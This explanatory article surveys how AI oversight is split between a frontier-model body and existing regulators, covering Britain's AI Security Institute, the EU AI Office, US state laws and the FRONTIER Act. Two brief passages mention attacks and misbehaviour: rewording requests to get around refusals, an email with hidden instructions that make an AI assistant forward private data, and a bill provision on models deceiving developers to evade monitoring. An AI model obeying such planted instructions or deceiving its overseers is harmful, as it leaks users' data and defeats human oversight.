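# Dividing AI oversight between a frontier body and existing regulators

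## Frontier models, other models and the bodies that oversee them

Under divided oversight of artificial intelligence, one specialised public body monitors the most capable AI models, while existing regulators with other main purposes handle the remaining models and most uses of AI. Those regulators cover fields such as medicines, finance, data protection and consumer protection. Britain created a specialised body in 2023, and the European Union's equivalent, the AI Office, gained enforcement powers in August 2026. Governments, researchers and companies disagree about where such a body's work should stop. The limit is hard to set partly because several organisations usually contribute to each AI product, and a public body can intervene at any of them.

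### From training to use

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, learns from broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Its developer starts with an enormous collection of text, images or other material and a network of adjustable numbers, known as weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time so that the network makes fewer mistakes, typically in predicting the next piece of a text. Further training gets the model to follow instructions and decline some requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

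Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and sell access through a chatbot or an interface that other companies' software can call. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Either way, a second company can train the model a little more on, say, medical records, connect it to a database and sell the result as a product, which a hospital then uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the corresponding roles in the EU's AI Act: the provider of the model, the provider of the system that contains it, and the deployer, who uses that system under its own authority. More loosely, "deployer" means anyone who uses a model in a product or service.

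Older AI rarely had such a long chain of developers, deployers and users. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer of a program that did one job knew what the job was and often worked alongside the customer, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses. Knowledge about the model is therefore divided among several parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will do with them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm would occur, but they are often smaller and less technically able. Users know their own purposes best but may not know about faults that developers or deployers have already found. A regulator who talks to only one of these parties will miss what the others know.

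A public body has different tools at each stage of a model's development and use. At the training stage, it can require notice of large training runs, inspect the developer's plans and, if the law allows, stop the training. *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), a proposal from the London AI company Conjecture, included all of these. Between training and release, a body can test the model and attach conditions. After release, it can watch for new dangers and order changes or withdrawal, although nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. When other organisations use the model, a medicines regulator can refuse to approve a diagnostic product built on it, and a data protection authority can stop a bank from feeding customers' records into it. Neither regulator needs to know much about how the model was developed.

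### What counts as frontier

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group from universities, think tanks and AI companies, did much to popularize the term in policy. It defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions the paper proposes come before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper also acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for regulation.

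Lawmakers need a test they can apply, and most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but they have set different thresholds. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares several of them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its top category starting at 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its interim reporting threshold for general-purpose models ten times higher. A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have been presumed to be in the EU's top category but would have fallen below the US threshold.

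The definitions also differ on whether they cover narrow models. Anderljung and colleagues excluded these models, such as one that only designs toxic compounds, because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better. The British government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called "frontier AI" a contested term and included narrow systems in the new institute's scope if they had high potential for harm.

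"Sub-frontier" means only that a model falls below the line that a particular law or body has drawn. The category includes spam filters, credit-scoring programs and chat models that narrowly missed the threshold. The label does not imply that a model is small or safe. A model can also change category without any change to its weights, either because a legislature moves the line or because the definition refers to the state of the art, which has since advanced.

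### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest way to divide oversight is by model. Conjecture proposed a "Frontier Threshold" for training runs. Britain's taskforce would oversee everything at or above the threshold, and other regulators would keep handling concerns about models below it. This division is appealing because most AI developers would never have to deal with the new body.

A government can also divide oversight by activity, with one body overseeing the development of models and others overseeing their use. Britain began by overseeing only their use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, quotes a government paper from July 2022: "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". It proposes adding a regulator for the most advanced development. Any such split needs a boundary between a model and the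 product around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) predicts that a vague boundary will lead to misplaced duties, duplicated work and gaps in enforcement.

If oversight is divided by kind of risk, the specialised body takes catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and existing regulators keep ordinary ones, such as unfair lending decisions. Britain moved this way in February 2025, when the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that its AI institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement also included fraud and child sexual abuse images in the institute's work, which fit only loosely under "catastrophic".

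The law can instead apply to particular companies. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Such a rule can cover everything a developer builds, large models and small ones.

These four divisions are different arrangements, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a leading AI company trains a small model, well under every compute threshold, and publishes the weights. A software firm adapts it into a tool that helps hospital staff decide which patients to see first. The tool turns out to rank some heart attacks as minor, and the original model turns out to give usable laboratory instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen.

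| Division | Who handles the faulty ranking of patients? | Who handles the pathogen instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| By model | Existing regulators | Existing regulators, if any has the powers |
| By activity | The medical regulator, since the fault lies in a product in use | The frontier body if this is a fault of development; existing regulators if it is misuse |
| By kind of risk | The medical regulator | The frontier body |
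| By company | The medical regulator for the tool, perhaps with the frontier body for the model | The frontier body |

Small changes to the facts can change which body is responsible. If a start-up had trained the same model, the division by company would send both problems to existing regulators, though the danger would be the same. If the model had been large, a strict division by model would make a frontier body responsible for the heart attacks, even though it may not employ any doctors. The pathogen instructions are the more troubling case, because the specialists who could assess them may have no authority over the model, and the regulators who oversee its uses may lack that expertise.

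Real arrangements mix the four. Labour's formula combines company, model and activity. The EU's AI Act sorts models by capability and applications by use. Several bodies enforce it, and the AI Office handles general-purpose models directly (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Other laws also apply to the same technology. In January 2026, after manipulated sexually explicit images appeared on X, the European Commission opened an investigation into the company over its Grok tool under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Timing may partly explain the choice of law, since the AI Office's enforcement powers had not yet begun. Still, the case shows that a regulator can pursue a harm from a general-purpose model without first determining whether the model exceeds a compute threshold.

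### Coordinating, testing and blocking

People who call for "a frontier body" can mean institutions with very different powers. The weakest kind is a coordinator that sets priorities, brings departments together and looks for gaps, while others do the testing and enforcing. Britain's AI Taskforce, which the prime minister created in July 2026, is close to this type. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), its job is to drive the government's overall AI strategy and to unlock growth and public sector reform. Because that remit covers AI in general, the taskforce illustrates the coordinating role but is not strictly a frontier body.

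A testing and advisory body examines models itself and tells governments and companies what it finds. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as set up in November 2023, is the standard example. The UK government said the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. It relied on pledges from the leading companies for access to models. Such a body can start work quickly because it needs no new law, and companies may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them. But if a developer declines to hand over a model or ignores a finding, the institute can do little beyond telling ministers.

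The strongest kind of oversight body can make rules and block releases, and the EU's AI Office comes nearest to this. According to the European Commission, the office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the office can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Officials intend to start with technical discussions and use these powers where discussion is not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes an intermediate option, borrowed from competition law, in which a developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk and the Commission makes them legally binding. The Commission can also amend the compute threshold, which helps determine which developers fall under the strictest rules.

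In the European example, developers do not need a licence from the AI Office before they release a model, so the office can block models mainly by having them removed from the market. The office also supervises general-purpose models below the systemic-risk line, so its remit covers both frontier and other models, though it has stronger powers over frontier models.

### How the question arose in Britain

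Britain's specialised body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers announced on 24 April 2023. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented it chiefly as a way to build national capability and spread the use of "safe and reliable" models, rather than as a safety body for the frontier. The money was to go into infrastructure and public service procurement. The government modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce.

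The emphasis changed within months. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly urged caution about the race to build more powerful AI, became chair in June and found that the responsible department employed only one frontier AI researcher. On 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its research team had more than 50 years of combined experience, and it took its new name the same day. Ministers told the UK Parliament in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the name reflected the body's role in evaluating risk at the frontier.

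The same statement also covers the other half of the arrangement, oversight by existing regulators. A white paper that March had left AI to them, under common principles, and ministers now listed what some of them were already doing. The Competition and Markets Authority had just published a review of foundation models. The medicines regulator had a roadmap for AI as a medical device, and the nuclear regulator was piloting a supervised trial of AI in its industry. The department had set up a central AI risk function to look for risks that fell between the regulators' remits.

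On 26 October 2023 the prime minister announced a permanent successor to the taskforce, the AI Safety Institute. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, confirmed this a week later. The institute kept the taskforce's research and testing, while the work of promoting AI, through public sector uses and national capability, stayed in the department. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that its work would not change. But the institute's 2023 founding document had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for early testing, and the 2025 announcement removed bias from its focus, and with it part of the institute's concern with everyday harm.

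It had not gained any power to compel. Labour promised binding rules for the leading developers before winning the 2024 election, and a year later Ritchie and colleagues recorded that the government had yet to deliver them. The July 2026 reorganisation moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, and the institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The new AI Taskforce is a separate body, though its name resembles that of the 2023 taskforce. The two bodies share at least one senior figure. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, one of the lead contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*, had been appointed vice-chair of the institute and would also advise the taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

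## The case for a body limited to the frontier

Much of the argument for limiting a specialised body to frontier models comes from *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that popularised the term. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that rules for particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure, are valuable, but thought these rules would miss some of the gravest dangers because of three problems that arise before anyone puts a model to a particular use.

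### Unexpected abilities, misuse and spread

The paper calls the first of these the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers train larger models with more computing power, the average error falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though it notes that researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform. Abilities also grow after release, as users train the model further, connect it to other software or find better ways to phrase requests. For example, simply asking a model to reason step by step significantly improved its answers. A developer could therefore release a model without knowing that it can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

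The deployment safety problem is that misuse of a released model is hard to prevent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wording that gets around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make the recipient's AI assistant forward private data. Developers often cannot tell good uses from bad ones, because the same fluent text may serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

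The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" called the spread of AI capabilities the proliferation problem. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars that year, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week. Competitors commonly matched a new result within one or two years. Thieves could also steal a model before its release.

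Together, these problems are a reason to regulate developers before they release a model. A medicines regulator supervises drug companies and does not deal with a terrorist group that wants a pathogen. If a model can help that group, the developer may be the only organisation that a regulator can both find and instruct. Developers also have remedies that their customers lack. Ritchie and colleagues mention changing the training data and teaching the model to refuse. They reply to the objection that governments should regulate only the uses of AI by arguing that other industries have rules for both the product and its use. For example, a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and doctors must still prescribe it properly.

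Ritchie and colleagues add a more speculative reason. If thousands of products come to depend on a few models, one fault could cause failures across the economy, much as the collapse of a large bank would. This is a good reason to supervise developers, but the danger comes from how many products use a model, so a cheap, popular model behind the frontier could be a more serious point of failure than the most capable one.

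### Standards, reporting and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. The first is a process in which developers, independent researchers and consumer representatives help write safety standards. Their initial list of standards would have developers assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people can control it, bring in outside experts, and use the results to decide how to release the model. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would need no extra restrictions. An assistant able to design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released, and the developer should consider deleting it. Developers would repeat a lighter assessment after release, perhaps every three months.

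Registration and reporting, the second block, would let regulators see what developers are doing, through compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third block is compliance. The mildest method the paper describes is voluntary certification. A supervisory authority could instead impose fines, or the government could require a licence. A licence to release a model would resemble drug approval. A licence to develop one would be closer to the American rules for testing experimental aircraft, and would also cover models that a company uses internally or that thieves might steal. According to the paper, licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023.

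*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues against leaving safety entirely to the companies, because competition pushes developers to spend too little on it and an accident could do more harm than any company could compensate. The paper recommends starting with broad principles and close supervision, since regulators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules.

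These proposals support frontier *rules*, which is a little different from supporting a frontier *body*. A footnote in the 2023 paper leaves open which new or existing agency should do the work. The paper also suggests that standards could cover foundation models in general, and it calls for governments to have better visibility into "a wider range of AI models". Only the heaviest measures, such as licensing, are clearly limited to frontier models.

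Later proposals describe the institution more specifically. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would define the frontier by scores on regularly updated benchmarks. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. All other models would be exempt. About a month earlier, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had suggested a similar idea, modelled on the supervision of aviation.

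### Why stop at the frontier

One argument is that very few people can do the testing. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy call such talent "the scarcest resource" and observe that it has increasingly moved into private companies. Hassabis wants the new body to have substantial funding, mostly from industry, partly so that it can hire these people. A government that finds twenty of them will get more from putting them on one team that studies a few models than from spreading them across twenty regulators.

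That is a convincing reason to put the experts in one place and give them priorities, but a weaker reason to limit by law what they may examine. If a small model shows signs of unusual skill in virology, the same team is still the best one to look at it, and a strict remit would stop them. A limit does have one practical merit, since it protects a small team from ministers and departments who would otherwise send it every problem involving AI.

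One argument for limiting the body to the frontier is proportionality. In a summary of the 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues expected frontier models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone, so regulation would reach only a "handful of well-resourced companies" and place "few or no burdens on other developers". Any company able to pay for such a model can presumably pay for its assessment. A small number of companies is also easier to supervise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the number at five to ten worldwide, all dependent on huge, visible computing facilities and a concentrated supply of chips.

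This argument works to the extent that expensive models are the dangerous ones. It also overstates the burden of simply being within a regulator's reach. Most of the burden on a start-up would come from audits, paperwork and waiting for permission. A law could spare small developers all of these and still let the frontier body test one of their models when it had good grounds. Some investors might dislike even that possibility, but it would be a much smaller burden.

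One argument for limiting the body to the frontier is that it would provide early warning. Ritchie and colleagues expect that general-purpose frontier systems will often be the first to develop dangerous capabilities. Officials who test those systems will learn of a danger before it is widespread and have time to prepare. They could, for instance, get DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, a precaution that Anderljung and colleagues recommended.

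Testing the most capable models can also reduce the need to test weaker ones. If the most capable model cannot do something dangerous, weaker models probably cannot either, so one reassuring result clears many models. Anderljung and colleagues considered defining the regulated class along these lines, but warned that a new algorithm or better data could make an apparently weaker model riskier. An alarming result does not save this work, because models just behind the frontier may be dangerous too, and in a year or two an ordinary model may have the same ability.

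The spread of dangerous capabilities to smaller models hardly mattered in 2023, because no released model was yet judged to pose severe risks to public safety. By July 2026, Hassabis was writing that frontier models had already posed challenges for cybersecurity. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts on theoretical grounds that returns to scale will diminish and the lead of very large models over modest ones will shrink, which is a reason to expect more of these dangers to reach smaller models. Early warning is a good reason to examine frontier models first, but not to stop monitoring a danger once smaller models pose it too.

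Proponents can give a better answer by asking how much each additional model adds to the risk. Anderljung and colleagues held that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm. When a hundred models can already do something, supervising the next one achieves little. Anderljung and colleagues also said that if millions of people could build models with dangerous capabilities, governments might need to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks. This reasoning justifies limiting the body to the frontier when no model below it has a dangerous ability, or when the ability is already widespread. Between those stages, there may be a period when only a few models have the ability and the first open-weight release would make a large difference. That release could easily come from a developer the body does not supervise.

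Proponents also argue that existing regulators know their own fields better. A medicines regulator understands hospitals and clinical trials, and a team of AI evaluators generally does not. This is true, but it applies equally to a hospital product built on a frontier model, so it supports dividing oversight between development and use at every level of capability. The argument does not apply to a sub-frontier model whose danger belongs to no particular field, such as one that gives out laboratory instructions for a pathogen.

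### What would happen to the other models

In July 2023 the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit research organisation, submitted *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* to a government consultation. In it, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) distinguished "application risk", which arises when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, from "development risk", which is already present when training ends. A face recognition system may be inaccurate or unfair, but it cannot misinterpret a blood test. All its risks come from its application, so the law for that application can deal with them. A frontier model, however, may have a dangerous ability that no one has found, whatever its intended use.

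The institute wanted governments to address application risk by applying existing law and updating it where necessary, starting with privacy, discrimination and consumer protection. It opposed the Australian government's idea of sorting AI systems into general risk levels, each with its own controls. A system might be likely to discriminate but unlikely to spread misinformation, and no one could tell from a single "high risk" label which precautions to take. Developers might also escape AI-specific rules by changing their software so it fell outside the legal definition of AI.

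For development risk, it proposed new rules requiring developers to show that a frontier model was safe before releasing it, as makers of drugs and genetically modified organisms must. It also recommended expert support for existing regulators and for the work on frontier rules, and suggested that one body could provide both. This design uses scarce staff well because the experts would regulate only the frontier, but a consumer or privacy regulator could call on them about any model.

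The submission is less clear about general-purpose models that fall short of the frontier. Its case for existing law rests on narrow systems such as face recognition and fraud detection, but a mid-sized chatbot is neither narrow nor subject to the proposed new rules. McCalman and colleagues partly recognised this difficulty, writing in a footnote that at least some of the standards should apply to foundation models broadly because it is hard to say which models qualify as frontier. Their reasoning may extend further than they took it, since a hidden dangerous ability is a development risk in any model, including one that newer models have overtaken.

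In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, commissioned by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that obligations should match risk and that thresholds are a normal way to achieve this. For example, American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny, while businesses with very low revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties. But risk usually rises gradually, and a threshold divides it at a single point. Bommasani and colleagues warn particularly against exempting developers by size, because small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. They would use training compute, if at all, only as a first filter.

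For harms that appear after release, supporters of a frontier-only body mainly suggest a reporting system. Developers would have to report serious incidents, users could report them voluntarily, and the government would pass the reports to agencies with the relevant expertise. Those agencies could often act under their existing powers, and a review would show where they needed new ones. If the duty to report extended beyond the largest developers, the government would also learn of dangers that frontier testing cannot reveal because they first appear in smaller models or in unexpected uses of them.

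### Whether the focus favours large companies

Critics suspect that frontier regulation suits the companies it regulates. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman broadly agree on a framework of outside testing and a single governing system. Hassabis promises that designation as a "Frontier Lab" would carry "significant prestige". The 2023 paper had co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the three authors who wrote its summary called suspicion of those ties "healthy". The paper also lists the concentration of power in licensed companies among the dangers of its own proposal.

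A common argument for a narrow remit is that it puts the costs on incumbents and leaves their challengers alone. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), defended the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, on this ground. The argument holds for companies that intend to stay below the threshold at which the rules apply. A company trying to catch up with the leaders would have to meet the rules just as it became a serious rival, although by then testing would probably cost little compared with training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

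Open-weight developers have more to worry about, because one of the precautions in the 2023 paper is the ability to withdraw a released model quickly, and they cannot do this once they have published the weights. A rule requiring it would favour companies that sell access to closed models, even if it applied equally to every developer above the threshold.

Limiting the body to frontier companies does not help with regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, and may make it worse. The body would deal with perhaps ten companies, recruit from them and lose staff to them. Under Hassabis's plan, it would also get most of its money from industry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this funding arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. According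 to Fortune (2026), Hassabis wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission would reportedly oversee the body.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested two other safeguards, waiting periods before regulators can work for companies they have supervised and the rotation of staff between roles. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adds panels drawn from several interest groups. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would bar industry from funding the work of defining what counts as safe, but let companies pay for shared testing equipment. Their proposal seems the most useful because it protects the decision companies would have most reason to influence.

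### Whether it distracts from present harms

Critics also complain that a frontier body draws attention to speculative disasters while AI is already doing damage. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) records the bluntest version, that "frontier AI" is hype that shifts attention from actual harms to doomsday scenarios. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in more detail that the United States never dealt with problems in the markets AI depends on, including data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, and that the race to regulate frontier models adds another quick fix. They favour a new expert agency, so their objection is to the narrow focus on frontier models.

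The objection that the dangers are hypothetical is much weaker than it was. According to Axios, fears about cyberattacks led American officials to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, over models from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. The objection that a focus on frontier AI would lead governments to neglect the risks of current systems is harder to dismiss. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address those risks and that frontier regulation should be "one part of a broader policy portfolio". The two kinds of work need different staff, since an expert on pathogens would be of little use in a case about unfair lending, but they still compete for ministers' attention, legislative time and money.

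A frontier body also cannot count on public support if it ignores what most people worry about. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that the public would not trust an institution that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and did not examine jobs, privacy and inequality. The Gradient Institute's plan would partly remedy this by requiring the experts on frontier models to help the regulators who handle everyday harms. Those regulators would still need the powers and budgets to act on the advice.

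## How the United States is drawing the split

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. Three states have their own, members of Congress have proposed several federal ones, and the White House has set up a task force that relies mainly on voluntary agreement. The American split is more complicated than Britain's because existing regulators work at two levels. Federal agencies supervise medicines, banks and consumer products, while each state has its own consumer protection and civil rights laws and an attorney general to enforce them. A federal frontier law can therefore change who handles other models by limiting what other federal agencies do or by displacing state law, which is called preemption.

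### What the states already require

California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on fairly light rules that require developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks and then follow it.

California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. All covered developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not give any official the power to block a model's release.

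New York uses the same compute threshold but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It puts its frontier office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and leaves court cases to the attorney general. The office's specialists have a narrow remit but work in an organisation that has long inspected companies. People who argue for or against a separate frontier body tend to overlook this arrangement.

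The state definitions are narrow in other ways too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. The laws also generally require actual harm before an event counts as a "critical safety incident". In California, the theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it leads to death or injury.

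Developers of models below 10^26 operations have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but like frontier developers, they still have to obey general state law. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general borrowed a consumer protection approach from New Mexico's case against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Such a suit does not depend on how much compute went into the model.

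### From the June draft to the July bill

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It opened with rules for frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also lists provisions on cybersecurity, education, fraud and the energy efficiency of data centres, many of them from earlier bipartisan bills.

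One of those earlier bills supplied a plan to establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint its director, who would oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors. The centre would have resembled Britain's AI Security Institute, with the advantage that no later administration could abolish it without Congress's approval.

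The draft relied on private auditors, called independent verification organisations, for enforcement. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* explains that these auditors could refer violations to the federal attorney general and to state attorneys general who chose to take part. The draft also let whistleblowers get their jobs back, with double back pay, if their company retaliated against them for reporting a violation of federal AI law.

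In exchange, the draft would have preempted state and local laws specifically aimed at the development of AI models, for three years according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper thought this language could displace all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because the preemption was so broad.

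Seven weeks after the draft appeared, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as the draft's "frontier-oversight core". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party. The bill leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections and does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Instead, it would create a new official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

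The sponsors also changed who was covered. Under the June draft, a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer. The July bill dropped that condition from the basic definition, so a well-funded start-up with no customers would have some duties once it trained a large enough model. The bill also added a kind of incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. But it narrowed what counts as a catastrophe by adopting the states' requirement that it arise from a single incident.

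### How the July bill would work

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including both the original training and later modifications. Developers of these models fall into one of three tiers, and the higher tiers carry all the duties of the lower ones.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses, restrictions and any risk assessments made under its safety framework. It would also have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

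A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Large developers would register with the Under Secretary, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they were following it. They would normally also send a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. This duty matters because a company can use a model internally for months before any customer, or any regulator of customers' products, sees it.

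The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These companies would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The bill would consider the measures adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to rely heavily on its own judgement, because there is no agreed way to compare, for example, faster medical research with a small chance of a pandemic. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

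Supporters see the use of private verifiers as a strength. In endorsements republished by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that legislators cannot write perfect rules for a technology that changes this fast, and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would do better. The approach also eases the shortage of government experts, but the Commerce Department still needs people who can tell a competent verifier from a lenient one before it grants a licence.

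The Secretary of Commerce would hold the strongest power. If a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, could last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

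The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could act against that official's advice. This would speed up decisions, and it would let a politician, rather than the specialists, decide whether to stop a company's most valuable product.

### Models below the bill's threshold

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model, so a model trained with too little compute to count as a frontier model cannot present one, whatever it can do. Even if such a model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen, the Secretary would have no power under the bill to order anyone to withdraw it.

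The leading AI company in the earlier example, which publishes the weights of a small model that turns out to give such instructions, would count as a frontier developer because of its other models. But its framework, published reports and incident disclosures would have to cover only its frontier models. Obernolte, quoted by Ripon Advance, said that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". Most of the duties apply only to models that are both among the most advanced and made by one of the largest developers.

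The Under Secretary could not correct this by regulation. The bill lets that official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and it provides no power to call in a dangerous model that falls below them. Yet it also requires the Under Secretary to set the thresholds so that they cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If smaller models became more dangerous as training methods improved, the Under Secretary would be required to cover them but unable to do so until Congress passed another law.

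The section on emergency orders contains one exception. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order against a frontier model would also apply to altered versions of it, including compressed ones, and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer therefore could not escape a suspension by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one, regardless of how much compute the new model used.

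This exception would do little about open-weight models. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. Someone with no connection to the company who had already downloaded the weights would apparently be free to keep altering them. The provision closes a loophole for the original developer but gives the government no general power over distilled models.

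### What the bill does to other federal agencies

The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains no savings clause for other federal agencies and no duty to consult them. It does not mention the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission or the banking regulators. These agencies would probably keep their ordinary powers, since American courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress repealed an older law without mentioning it. But the bill would give them no new money, staff or authority, and no regular way to receive the incident reports made under it.

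A separate clause makes emergency orders the only way for any federal department, agency or official, including the president, to limit a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A limit imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could go to court.

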